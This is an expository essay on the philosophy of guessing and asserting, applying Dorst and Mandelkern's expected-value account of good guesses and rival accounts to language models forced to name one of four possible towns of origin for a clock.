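# Guessing and asserting: what an AI model does when it must pick an answer

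## Speech acts, norms and forced answers

To guess is to answer a question without being sure of the answer. Philosophers of language treat guessing as a distinct act, alongside asserting, promising and asking, and hold it to different standards. An answer that would be reckless as a claim to know can be a good guess. This matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people and software often give a model no way to decline a question. The model then usually produces a plain declarative sentence that looks the same as an assertion.

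Suppose a user has inherited an unsigned table clock. Family papers show that it comes from Augsburg, Nuremberg, Strasbourg or Prague, and the user asks a model which. The model's probabilities are Augsburg 38%, Nuremberg 30%, Strasbourg 20% and Prague 12%. It must name one town, and it answers, "The clock comes from Augsburg." Augsburg is the most likely town, but by the model's estimate the sentence has a 62% chance of being false. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what kind of speech act the sentence is, if it is one at all.

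### Force and norm

A speech act is something a speaker does in saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines it more exactly as a type of act that someone can perform by meaning that they are performing it. A person can resign by saying "I resign", but nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you", so resigning is a speech act and convincing is not. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who founded the general theory, distinguished the content of an utterance, which is the literal meaning of its words, from its force, which is how the speaker means them. "You'll be more punctual in the future" has the same content whether the speaker means it as a prediction, a command or a threat.

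The clock sentence can likewise be an assertion from a curator who has the maker's bill in hand or a guess from a museum quiz visitor who knows nothing about clocks. Grammar does not distinguish the two, since both speakers use the same declarative sentence. A speaker can also utter a declarative sentence without asserting anything. In the encyclopedia's example, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining" when it happens to be raining, and so says something true but asserts nothing. There are therefore at least three possibilities for the model's output: an assertion, a guess, or a string of words with no speech act behind it.

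According to the encyclopedia, the acts differ in the commitment the speaker openly takes on. Someone who asserts a claim must be ready to answer "How do you know?" and must withdraw the claim if they have no adequate reply. A conjecture, a claim put forward as having some support but not enough to assert it, requires some reason in its favour, while a guess requires none. All three are right or wrong depending on where the clock comes from.

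Commitments of this kind suggest that each act has a norm, a condition that a speaker must meet for an act of that type to be proper. Timothy Williamson set the pattern for the modern debate in 1996 with a schema: one must assert p only if p has property C. The dispute is over what C is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out the main candidates:

- Knowledge: assert only what you know (Williamson, followed by DeRose, Stanley and many others).
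- Justified belief: assert only what you justifiably believe (Kvanvig), or, in a version from Lackey and Douven, only what it would be rational for you to believe, whether or not you do.
- Belief: assert only what you believe (Bach, Hindriks).
- Truth: assert only what is true (Weiner, Whiting).

The proposed norms give different results for the clock. The knowledge norm rules out asserting "Augsburg" at 38% confidence, even if the clock does come from there. The truth norm permits the assertion if the town is right, which nobody in the conversation can check. The two norms that mention belief are harder to apply, because the result depends on how much confidence belief requires. Most people would say more than 38%. But *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) defends a view, taken from the philosopher Ben Holguín, that a person's beliefs are their best guesses. On that view, someone could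 rationally believe "Augsburg" on these figures. The debate over the knowledge norm remains open, both in argument and in experiments on ordinary speakers.

A speech act can violate a norm of this kind and still count as that speech act. Williamson compares speech acts with games, where a player does not stop playing just by breaking a rule. Gaszczyk's survey *Norms of Speech Acts* concludes that a false assertion is still an assertion, and adds that other considerations can override the norm, as when a false assertion would save a life. So even if "The clock comes from Augsburg" would be an improper assertion, the model may have been asserting it rather than guessing.

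The survey also notes a circularity in the debate, since which utterances an author counts as assertions tends to depend on the norm that author already favours. Williamson rejects the truth norm partly because it would count conjectures and predictions as assertions. Rachel McKinnon requires in essence only that the speaker have supportive reasons, so her class of assertions runs from guessing to guaranteeing, and she sees no good reason to divide it. Gaszczyk observes that authors very rarely argue for the boundary they draw. Anyone who says that guessing is a different act from asserting has therefore already taken a side, at least against the broadest norms.

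### Questions and credences

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dorst and Mandelkern follow a standard treatment in linguistics and model a question as a set of complete answers, which are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The user's question about the clock has four complete answers. "Augsburg or Nuremberg" is a partial answer because it combines two of them, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities, 68%.

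The clock's percentages match those in Dorst and Mandelkern's leading example, in which an applicant named Latif must choose between Yale (38%), Harvard (30%), Stanford (20%) and NYU (12%). Most people find "Yale" a natural guess about where he will go. But if the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?", the only complete answers are "yes" at 38% and "no" at 62%, so "yes" is a strange guess, even though nobody's confidence has changed. How good a guess is therefore depends on the question as well as the probability, which Dorst and Mandelkern explain as a trade-off between being probable and being informative.

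The set of complete answers depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted. The clock has four possible origins because the family papers limit them to four towns. If it might also come from Vienna, the four towns no longer cover every possibility, and percentages that add up to 100 across them overstate the probability of each town.

The word "guess" covers both a mental state, having something as one's answer, and the speech act of giving that answer. Dorst and Mandelkern are mainly concerned with the mental state. They note that a person can privately settle on Augsburg but say "I don't want to guess", which they describe, crediting Diego Feinmann, as a way of opting out of the question. We can usually accept that a person has the mental state, but it is unclear whether a language model does, even though anyone can read the answer it gives.

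### Probabilities over words

A language model produces probabilities, which people may naturally take for credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe where these probabilities come from. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each number estimates how likely that token is to come next. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these numbers, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a town name that takes several tokens is the product of their probabilities.

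After "The clock comes from", a language model assigns some probability to "Augsburg", and some to "Prague", "a" and "southern". These probabilities estimate how the text will continue. They can differ in several ways from the probability that the clock comes from each town.

One problem is that the user of a model can often choose its temperature, a number that divides the scores before they are converted into probabilities. Suppose the four names had probabilities of 38, 30, 20 and 12% at a temperature of 1, and no other answer was possible. The same scores would give about 50, 31, 14 and 5% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 31, 28, 23 and 18% at 2. The probabilities change even though the model has received no new information about the clock. Keeling and Street raise this as an objection to measuring a model's confidence by asking it the same question a hundred times and looking at the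 spread of answers. They allow that the temperature used in training, typically 1, might be a privileged setting, but they still find no explanation of why the spread should reliably reflect the model's credences.

Writing habits also affect the probabilities a model gives to words. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. If writers on old clocks discuss Augsburg more than its share of surviving clocks warrants, a model that has learned from them will favour the word for that reason alone. Matching words to answers is also difficult. "Augsburg" and "It's an Augsburg piece" are different strings with the same meaning, so their probabilities should be added together, but it is much less clear where to count "probably Augsburg".

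The most important gap for forced answers arises when the model's task is to be right. Wagner and Abend use the example of a coin that favours heads. Someone who wants to predict a toss correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time, so the probability of the word is 1 while the probability of the event is unchanged. By the same reasoning, an ideal answerer of the clock question would almost always say "Augsburg", even with a credence of 38%. Researchers often find that a model's probability for its answer exceeds how often such answers are correct, and they call this overconfidence or poor calibration. Wagner and Abend call that diagnosis a category error, because the two quantities are not supposed to match.

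That argument is about what an ideal predictor would do. The observed gap fits it, but a model that misjudged how much it knew would show the same gap, so finding the gap in a particular model does not show which explanation is right. Either way, a high probability for the word "Augsburg" does not prove that the model is highly confident that the town is the right answer. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state its probabilities in its answer, though they concede that current models often do this badly.

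None of this establishes that a model has credences, meaning degrees of confidence in individual propositions. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have them but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can train a second, smaller network to read a model's internal activity and predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that the activity holds information about truth, but it does not show that the model attaches a degree of confidence to each proposition. The four percentages in the clock case are therefore stipulated. They are probabilities assigned to the towns, such as the model might give in a careful written report, and they leave open whether anything in the model amounts to a state of confidence.

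### Four ways to force an answer

An answer is forced when the format, the scoring or the instruction leaves no acceptable way to decline. Declining, or abstention, includes asking for clarification as well as saying "I don't know". The clock question can rule out abstention in four ways, which differ in who reads the result and what that reader can tell from it.

In a multiple-choice format, the model sees four lettered towns and must return a letter, with no option for expressing doubt. The format also fixes the set of complete answers, so if the clock came from Vienna, which is not listed, the model would have to pick a wrong town. Whoever sets such a test generally has the answer key. Gaszczyk proposes treating exam questions as a different speech act from ordinary inquiries because the person asking has access to the answer and wants to find out whether the other party does too. A wrong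 letter may misinform that person about the model, but not about the clock.

A required output field is more likely to mislead. An auction house might use the model to fill in its catalogue, with software that will not save a record until "place of origin" contains one of the four towns. The model enters "Augsburg", and unless the record has another field for remarks, it cannot add a hedge. A bidder later reads "Augsburg" in print beside the dimensions and the weight, with no sign of the percentages or that the field could not be left blank.

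Scoring can force a model to answer even when it is allowed to abstain. Suppose a correct town earns one point, and a wrong town and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Naming Augsburg then has an expected score of 0.38, and even naming Prague has 0.12, so abstaining always lowers the model's expected score. A reader who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model was fairly sure or guessed because wrong answers carried no penalty.

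When a user says "just pick one", the request presses the model to choose a town but doesn't restrict how it words the answer. "Augsburg, though Nuremberg is close behind" does what the user wants. This user also knows that the model answered because it was told to pick, which the bidder with the catalogue doesn't know. If the user copies the town into a letter to a buyer, the buyer won't know it either.

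The pressures often combine, as in a multiple-choice test that gives no credit for a blank. In each setting, the model may give the same answer with the same 38% confidence. Is that answer a guess, a defective assertion, or neither? If it is a guess, what makes it a good one? And what wording, number or layout should mark it, so that a reader who did not see the question being asked does not mistake it for a claim to know?

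## What makes one guess better than another

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a guesser aims to give an answer that is both probable and informative, and that these aims conflict. "It comes from one of those four towns" is certain to be true, but the user already knew it. "Augsburg" would fully answer the question, but it is more likely to be false than true. They hold that a good guess best balances the two aims under some reasonable weighting of them. The idea goes back to the American philosopher William James, who in 1897 contrasted the aim of believing truths with the aim of avoiding errors.

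### Which guesses sound right

Dorst and Mandelkern start from judgements about which answers sound natural. Carried over from the law schools to the four towns, the judgements come out like this:

| Guess | Probability | Sounds natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Augsburg | 38% | yes |
| Augsburg or Nuremberg | 68% | yes |
| Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg | 88% | yes |
| Nuremberg | 30% | no |
| Augsburg or Strasbourg | 58% | no |
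| Not Augsburg | 62% | no |

"Not Augsburg" amounts to "Nuremberg, Strasbourg or Prague", since the family papers rule out every other town. It is much more likely to be true than "Augsburg", but it is an odd reply to someone who asked which town. "Augsburg or Strasbourg" is odd because it skips Nuremberg, which is more likely than Strasbourg.

Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people sometimes make guesses like "Nuremberg", but they claim it would be irrational to have that as your answer if these were your credences. Their evidence is their own sense of what sounds right, both here and in a second example about the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. In that example, the chances are Biden 35%, Sanders 28%, Warren 18%, Bloomberg 13% and Buttigieg 6%, and "Biden or Sanders" sounds fine to them while "Biden or Warren" does not. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no experiments on these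 patterns.

### Three rules that fail

The obvious rule, to guess only what is more likely than not, is wrong because it forbids the good guess "Augsburg" and allows the bad guess "not Augsburg".

Another rule is to always name the single most likely answer. This allows "Augsburg" and excludes all the odd guesses in the table. But it also excludes "Augsburg or Nuremberg", which is a sensible reply from someone who doesn't want to commit to one town.

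A more flexible rule would allow any answer whose probability is above a fixed threshold. To allow "Augsburg", which is a good guess, the threshold must be below 38%. But any threshold that low also allows two bad guesses that are more probable, "Augsburg or Strasbourg" at 58% and "not Augsburg" at 62%.

Whether an answer is a good guess depends on how its probability compares with its rivals', so a threshold can't settle it, even if each answer has its own. Dorst and Mandelkern object that anyone proposing separate thresholds would have to explain what sets them. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, makes the stronger objection that an answer can become more probable and yet stop being a good guess. Suppose two people consult different experts about a race between three horses, A, B and C. The first hears that their chances of winning are 40%, 35% and 25%, and the second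 hears 45%, 50% and 5%. The first can sensibly think that A will win. The second should favour B, despite being more confident in A than the first person is. If 40% meets the threshold for "A will win", 45% does too, so the threshold can't explain why A is a good guess only for the first person.

### Five constraints

Dorst and Mandelkern replace these rules with five constraints. They credit the first two to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the next two to Holguín.

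- Improbable guessing: a good guess can have a probability below 50%.
- Question sensitivity: whether an answer is a good guess depends on the question, as well as on the guesser's credence in the answer.
- Optionality: a guess may combine any number of complete answers, from one to all of them.
- Filtering: a good guess never includes a complete answer while leaving out a more probable one.
- Fit: a good guess consists of whole complete answers, with nothing added that cuts across them.

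A good guess can be very improbable. Holguín describes a lottery with 100 tickets, in which one person holds 48 and 52 others hold one each. If asked who will win, most of us would name the person with 48 tickets, even though that person will probably lose. He then imagines a lottery with 1,000 tickets, in which one person holds ten and 990 others hold one each. He argues that naming the person with ten tickets is still acceptable, though so is saying "I don't know". If he is right, a guess can be good however low its probability, as long as every rival answer is less probable.

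Because of question sensitivity, a good answer to one question can even imply a bad answer to another. In another of Holguín's cases, spies are looking for James Bond. There is a 40% chance that he is in London and a 20% chance for each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. "London" is a good answer to "Which city is he in?", but "the United Kingdom" is a bad answer to "Which country is he in?", because there is a 60% chance that he is in Germany. This is so even though the spies know that London is in the United Kingdom.

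The clock raises the same difficulty when the question changes from "Which town is it from?" to "Is it from Augsburg?" Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, regards such patterns as a pressing puzzle for theories of guessing, and perhaps for theories of belief and knowledge too. The conflict often stays hidden in conversation. Someone who has just guessed "Augsburg" will naturally say yes when asked "So you think it's from Augsburg?" Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that the original question still applies at that point, so the four towns remain the alternatives. A reader who finds the answer without the question cannot tell whether the alternatives to "Augsburg" were three separate towns or everywhere else combined.

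Optionality allows even the answer that names all four towns. That answer would be a strange reply to someone who asked for a guess, but it is reasonable enough as a state of mind, since the guesser commits to nothing beyond what they are sure of. Filtering also allows ties, because it rules out a guess only when the guess leaves out something strictly more probable than something it includes. "Heads" is a fine guess about a fair coin, although tails is just as likely.

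There are fifteen ways to combine one or more of the four towns: four single towns, six pairs, four sets of three and the full list. Filtering leaves one combination of each length, and optionality permits all four. Together, the constraints allow these four guesses about the clock and exclude the other eleven.

Fit excludes answers such as "Augsburg, and it's cold in London today", but some additions are fine. "Augsburg, in about 1620" sounds natural even if nobody asked for a date. According to Dorst and Mandelkern, listeners readily accept a slightly finer question, here one about both place and date, and the answer fits that question. The weather in London has too little to do with the clock for listeners to accept a question about both.

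### The formula

To explain the constraints, Dorst and Mandelkern assign each guess a value that depends on whether it is true and how informative it is. A guess's informativity is the share of the question's complete answers that it rules out. "Augsburg" rules out three of the four towns, so its informativity is 3/4. "Augsburg or Nuremberg" has an informativity of 1/2, a guess that names three towns has 1/4, and one that names all four has 0.

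On this measure "Prague" is as informative as "Augsburg", because both answers settle the question completely. On some other measures "Prague" would be more informative because it is more surprising. Dorst and Mandelkern also argue against measuring a guess by its effect on the listener's credences. Suppose everyone knows that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Hearing somebody guess "heads" or "tails" changes nobody's credences, so the two guesses would be equally good on such a measure, even though only "heads" is a good guess.

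The value of a true guess p depends on its informativity, I(p), and on a number J, which is 1 or more and represents how much the guesser values informativity. A true guess is worth J raised to the power I(p). A true answer that rules nothing out is worth 1 whatever J is. When J is 1, all true answers are worth the same. When J is 16, each further town ruled out doubles the value, so true answers naming four, three, two and one towns are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. When J is above 1, even a complete answer is worth less than J, because it cannot rule itself out, but its value comes close to J when a question has many complete answers.

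A false guess has a value of 0. Since guessers don't know whether their guess is true, they have to go by its expected value, which weights each possible value by its probability. Writing P(p) for the guesser's credence in p:

E(p) = P(p) × J^I(p) + (1 − P(p)) × 0 = P(p) × J^I(p)

A guess is permissible if, for some value of J, no other answer has a higher expected value. Dorst and Mandelkern don't insist on this exact formula. They say various other measures would produce most of the same constraints, though they think none does so as elegantly.

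The formula also distinguishes a good guess from a lucky one. If the clock turns out to be from Prague, "Augsburg" was worth nothing and "Prague" would have had the highest possible value. But given these credences, "Augsburg" was still a good guess and "Prague" a bad one.

### Why filtering and fit follow

The proof of filtering takes only a few lines. Suppose a guess p includes a complete answer a and leaves out a more probable one, b. Let p′ be the same guess with b in place of a. It rules out just as many complete answers as p, so I(p′) = I(p), and its probability is higher by P(b) − P(a). Therefore

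E(p′) − E(p) = (P(b) − P(a)) × J^I(p) > 0

for every J. Whatever the guesser's J, p′ is better than p, so p is never permissible.

"Augsburg or Strasbourg", at 58%, is therefore always a worse guess than "Augsburg or Nuremberg", at 68%. "Not Augsburg" is worse than "not Prague", which also leaves three towns but has a probability of 88% rather than 62%. In a short summary of their paper, Dorst and Mandelkern give this as the whole explanation of why such guesses sound wrong.

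By the same reasoning, equally informative answers always rank in order of probability. The auction house's catalogue software accepts exactly one town, so the ranking is Augsburg, Nuremberg, Strasbourg, Prague no matter how much the guesser values informativity (J). J matters only when the guesser can decide how much to say.

Fit follows in a similar way. "Augsburg, and it's cold in London today" rules out the same three towns as "Augsburg" but is less likely to be true, so it has a lower expected value at every value of J. "Augsburg, or it's cold in London today" rules out no towns and has a lower expected value than the full list, which is certain to be true.

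Both proofs work for any formula under which every true guess is worth more than every false one, and two guesses with the same truth value and informativity are worth the same.

### Where the best guess changes

Since only filtered guesses can win, finding the best guess about the clock means comparing four expected values. This is how they come out at four settings of J:

| Guess | Expected value | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
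|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four towns | 1 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg | 0.88 × J^(1/4) | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Augsburg or Nuremberg | 0.68 × J^(1/2) | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Augsburg | 0.38 × J^(3/4) | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |

The switching points come from starting with the full list and dropping the least likely town each time. Dropping Prague improves the guess when

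0.88 × J^(1/4) > 1, so J^(1/4) > 1.1364, so J > 1.67.

Dropping Strasbourg as well improves it when

0.68 × J^(1/2) > 0.88 × J^(1/4), so J^(1/4) > 0.88/0.68 = 1.2941, so J > 2.80.

Dropping Nuremberg, which leaves only Augsburg, improves it when

0.38 × J^(3/4) > 0.68 × J^(1/2), so J^(1/4) > 0.68/0.38 = 1.7895, so J > 10.25.

We only need to compare guesses that differ by one town. Dropping a town always multiplies the value of a true answer by J^(1/4), but it also divides the probability of being right by a factor that rises at each step, from 1.1364 to 1.2941 to 1.7895. The factor rises because each town dropped is at least as likely as the last and is taken from a smaller total. So once dropping a town doesn't improve the guess, dropping the next one won't either. Since the three values of J at which the best guess changes are in strictly rising order, each length of guess is best for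 some range of J. This is optionality for the clock question, and Dorst and Mandelkern prove it for every finite question in the same way.

At the last switching point, a true "Augsburg" is worth about 5.7 times as much as a true "one of those four". Naming a single town with a 38% chance of being right makes sense only if the guesser values a definite answer at least that highly.

### Levi's earlier measure

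Dorst and Mandelkern's closest predecessor is the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1967 proposed a theory of when to accept a conclusion on uncertain evidence. *Potential Answers* (Olsson 2006) sets out Levi's measure, which is the probability of an answer minus q times the share of complete answers it leaves open, assuming that all complete answers count equally. The number q, between 0 and 1, is the inquirer's boldness.

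In Olsson's example, an inquirer wants to predict the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction and gives red a probability of 90%, white 9% and blue 1%. If q is 0.3, "red" scores 0.9 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80 and "red or white" scores 0.99 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.79, so the inquirer should accept "red". If q is 0.2, "red or white" scores higher.

In the clock example, adding a town to an answer raises the score by that town's probability and lowers it by q/4, so the best answer includes every town with a probability above q/4. Even for the boldest inquirer, with q at 1, the threshold is 25% and the best answer is "Augsburg or Nuremberg". "Augsburg" alone would be the best answer only if q were above 1.2. Levi doesn't allow q above 1, because an inquirer would then score higher by accepting a contradiction than by accepting nothing new.

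Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge that Levi's measure yields many of their constraints, but say that it violates optionality when probabilities are tied, as with a fair coin. The problem also arises without ties, as in the clock example, where the four probabilities all differ. But this is less of a fault in a theory of acceptance than in a theory of guessing. Levi's inquirer adds an accepted answer to what they fully believe, and it seems wise not to do that with "Augsburg" at 38%.

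Dorst and Mandelkern also object to how Levi's measure ranks answers that are not the best. If the question is whether the clock comes from Augsburg, "yes" scores 0.38 − q/2, which is negative when q is above 0.76. A contradiction scores 0, so an inquirer that bold would have to rank "It does and it doesn't" above "yes". Their formula also gives a contradiction 0, but it gives every answer that might be true a higher score.

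### Clusters and the choice of J

Some permissible guesses still sound strange. Suppose the probabilities were Augsburg 40%, Nuremberg 39%, Strasbourg 11% and Prague 10%. "Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg" satisfies all five constraints, but it sounds odd because it includes Strasbourg and leaves out Prague, which is only one percentage point less likely. People tend to avoid guesses that separate answers with similar probabilities, a pattern Dorst and Mandelkern call clustering. They treat it as a tendency rather than a constraint because guessing "heads" on a fair coin toss splits a tie and is still fine, and because some such guesses sound stranger than others.

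Dorst and Mandelkern explain this by proposing that people tend to choose a J that makes one guess stand out from the others. To measure this, they divide the guess's expected value by the highest expected value of any other answer that fits the question. They call the largest ratio that any J can produce the guess's distinctiveness.

In the near-tie, "Augsburg or Nuremberg" stands out most when J is about 5.06, which makes J^(1/4) equal to 1.5 and the guess's expected value 0.79 × 2.25 = 1.78. The next-best answers, "Augsburg" and "Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg", are both at 1.35, so the ratio is 1.32. The three-town guess never stands out this much, because replacing Strasbourg with Prague gives an equally informative guess with a probability of 89% instead of 90%. Its ratio is therefore at most about 1.01 for any J.

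Distinctiveness changes as the probabilities bunch together:

| Probabilities (Augsburg, Nuremberg, Strasbourg, Prague) | Augsburg or Nuremberg | Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|
| 38, 30, 20, 12% | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| 40, 35, 15, 10% | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 40, 39, 11, 10% | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10% | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Experimenters could test the proposal's predictions. With the clock's original figures, "Augsburg" alone is the most distinctive guess, at 1.27. If the 32% that belongs to Strasbourg and Prague is instead split among 32 towns with 1% each, "Augsburg" stays at 1.27, but "Augsburg or Nuremberg" rises to 1.33 and becomes the most distinctive guess. More people should then name both towns, although neither town's probability has changed.

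Dorst and Mandelkern say that J belongs to the guesser's state of mind and can change from one question to the next, but they don't say whether it is more like a preference or a prior opinion, or whether people can set it at will. They don't think it simply follows the practical stakes, since pressure can make people say something other than their real guess. They suggest that listeners can tell what J a speaker is using from phrases such as "surely" and "I'd guess, but it's hard to say", and so how far the answer rests on confidence and how far on a wish to be informative.

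Without an independent way to measure J, an observer can only infer it from the guess. If someone says "Augsburg", their J must be above 10.25; if they say "Augsburg or Nuremberg", it must be between 2.80 and 10.25. The formula alone therefore does little to predict which of the four permissible guesses a person will make, and Dorst and Mandelkern say that such predictions are not their goal. Their account does explain why the other eleven are bad.

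J is also hard to take literally as a measure of how much someone values informativity when a question has very many answers. In Holguín's lottery with 100 tickets, naming the person with 48 of them is the best guess once J is above about 3. In his lottery with 1,000 tickets, ruling out one more of the 991 entrants adds only 1/991 to a guess's informativity, so naming the person with ten tickets is best only if J is above 1.1^991, or about 10^41. The guess still fits the formula, because J has no upper limit, but the people who make it surely don't value a definite answer that much. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, objects to a related effect of the number of answers and proposes a different formula.

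### Are all false guesses equally bad?

The formula gives every false guess a value of 0. Dorst and Mandelkern defend this with a case like the following. One person guesses "Augsburg", another guesses "Augsburg or Nuremberg", and the clock turns out to be from Strasbourg. They argue that neither guess seems better, because both ruled out the right answer. They acknowledge that some false guesses can seem partly true, or closer to the truth than others, but set those cases aside.

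Skipper accepts the assumption for the sake of argument but wonders whether a specific false guess might be better than a vague false one, just as a specific true guess is better than a vague true one. If the value of a false guess depended only on its informativity, and every true guess were still worth more than every false one, the proofs of filtering and fit would still hold. The switching points could move, but the same kinds of guess would be ruled out.

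Near misses are more damaging to filtering, because their value depends on which wrong answer the guesser gave. In the search for Bond, suppose that naming the wrong city in the right country is worth a fraction c of naming the right city. "London" has a 40% chance of being right and no chance of being a near miss, since all the other cities are in Germany. "Berlin" has a 20% chance of being right and a 40% chance of being a near miss, so it is worth 0.2 + 0.4c, compared with 0.4 for "London". If c is more than a half, "Berlin" is the better guess even though it is only half as likely to be true, which violates filtering.

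Dorst and Mandelkern could reply that anyone who gives so much credit for the right country is really asking which country Bond is in, and "Germany" is the best answer to that question. The reply is less convincing when the answers lie on a scale. Suppose the user asks which decade the clock dates from, and the probabilities are 30% for the 1590s, 25% for the 1640s, 24% for the 1650s and 21% for the 1660s. Under Filtering, someone who names one decade should say the 1590s. But "the 1650s" has a 70% chance of being right to within a decade, so a restorer choosing suitable materials might well prefer it. A coarser question would favour "1640 to 1669", which is sensible but doesn't explain why the 1650s are the best single decade to name.

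The difficulty comes partly from the word "accuracy", which Dorst and Mandelkern use for the probability that a guess is true. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) point out in *Better permissible guesses* that scientists use the word for how close an answer is to the truth. The two senses differ for ranges as well. Dorst and Mandelkern say that people who give a range for an unknown quantity want it to be broad enough to be accurate and narrow enough to be informative. If every false guess is worth 0, a range that misses the true date by one year is no better than one that misses it by a century.

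For the clock's four towns, the assumption makes little difference. Augsburg and Nuremberg are both in southern Germany, so a user looking for a suitable specialist might give some credit for naming one when the answer is the other. If that near miss earns a fraction c of full credit, "Augsburg" has an expected score of 0.38 + 0.30c and "Nuremberg" 0.30 + 0.38c. "Augsburg" therefore scores higher unless c = 1, which would mean the user doesn't care which of the two towns it is.

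## Rival accounts of good guessing and the experiments

Dorst and Mandelkern's proofs of filtering and fit also work for many other formulas. Their critics therefore mostly accept the same four candidate guesses about the clock: "Augsburg", "Augsburg or Nuremberg", "Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg", and the full list. They disagree about how many towns a guesser may name and whether that choice needs a formula.

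### When the list of answers grows

Suppose the family papers had left 34 towns open instead of four, with Augsburg still at 38%, Nuremberg at 30%, and the other 32 towns at 1% each. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, someone who would have said "Augsburg" now has a reason to add Nuremberg, because leaving it out rules out only one more town in 34. "Augsburg" beats "Augsburg or Nuremberg" when J is above 10.25 with four towns, but J has to be above about 390 million with 34.

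Skipper objects to this with the example of a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the rest of the field shares the other 1%. Anyone who cares even a little about being specific will say "Woods". But if J is 5 and the question lists each player separately, the formula favors "Woods or Mickelson" once the rest of the field reaches 157 players. Raising J increases the number of players needed for the switch but doesn't prevent it.

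He proposes a constraint called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he adapts from rational choice theory. A diner's preference for crème brûlée over tarte Tatin shouldn't depend on whether the menu also has mille-feuille. Likewise, which of two guesses is better should depend only on how probable each is and how many complete answers each includes.

Some people will feel the opposite about less lopsided cases. If Woods has a 50% chance, Mickelson 40% and a hundred amateurs 0.1% each, the two professionals stand out, and "Woods or Mickelson" seems a natural guess. Skipper replies by imagining that a third professional with a 10% chance drops out injured, and the organisers replace him with the hundred amateurs. He thinks it would be odd to change one's guess from "Woods" to "Woods or Mickelson" on hearing this, though he grants that not everyone will agree. Dorst and Mandelkern's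 idea of distinctiveness predicts this kind of switch.

Skipper's other complaint is about guessing when all the outcomes are equally likely. On a fair coin, a guesser with J at 4 is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails". On a fair die, the same guesser does best by naming four of the six numbers, which has an expected value of 1.06, against 1 for naming all six and 0.53 for naming one. No other value of J makes all the guesses about the die equally good. Skipper thinks some possible attitude should leave a guesser neutral between them, as a gambler who doesn't mind risk is neutral between a certain dollar and a one-in-six chance of six dollars. He calls this constraint Neutrality.

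His replacement formula changes only the measure of informativity. If a question has n complete answers and a guess p includes c of them, then

E(p) = P(p) × J^ln(n/c)

The second factor equals (n/c)^ln(J), so the length of the list, n, cancels when we compare two guesses about the same question. When J is e, about 2.72, a true guess is worth n/c, which is what a fair bet on an even distribution would pay. All guesses about the die then have an expected value of 1.

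On the original clock figures, both formulas permit the same four guesses, at different values of J:

| Best guess | J in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula | J in Skipper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| All four towns | below 1.67 | below 1.56 |
| Augsburg, Nuremberg or Strasbourg | 1.67 to 2.80 | 1.56 to 1.89 |
| Augsburg or Nuremberg | 2.80 to 10.25 | 1.89 to 2.32 |
| Augsburg | above 10.25 | above 2.32 |

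The new formula has an advantage when the list of possible answers is long. With 34 towns, "Augsburg" is still a better guess than "Augsburg or Nuremberg" whenever J is above 2.32. In Holguín's lottery with 1,000 tickets, naming the person who holds ten of them requires a J of just under 2, compared with about 10^41 under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula.

Skipper's formula violates optionality, the principle that a guesser may name any number of answers. In the near-tie from the discussion of clusters, Augsburg has a probability of 40%, Nuremberg 39%, Strasbourg 11% and Prague 10%. As J rises, "Augsburg or Nuremberg" starts to score higher than the full list before the three-town guess does, so the three-town guess is never best. Dorst and Mandelkern call such a guess odd but permissible, while Skipper's formula rules it out.

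Skipper thinks that is a natural explanation of why it sounds odd. But the formula also produces a sharp cut-off. In a race where the favourite has a 50% chance and two other horses share the rest, it allows a guess of two horses only if the second has a chance of more than about 27.4%. Nothing in ordinary judgement suggests a boundary there. Skipper answers that the boundary follows from a formula with independent support, so he didn't insert it by hand.

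### Doing without a formula

Both formulas belong to epistemic utility theory, which treats success in getting at the truth as a kind of utility and favors the option with the highest expected utility. Linnemann and Azhar think a theory of guessing doesn't need this approach. They instead use the Pareto front, a concept common in economics and engineering. It is the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

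A guess is permissible on their account if it is made up of complete answers and no other such guess is better on probability or specificity and at least as good on the other. "Augsburg or Strasbourg" fails because "Augsburg or Nuremberg" is just as specific and more probable. "Augsburg" passes because every more probable guess names more towns. For the clock, the front consists of the same four guesses as before.

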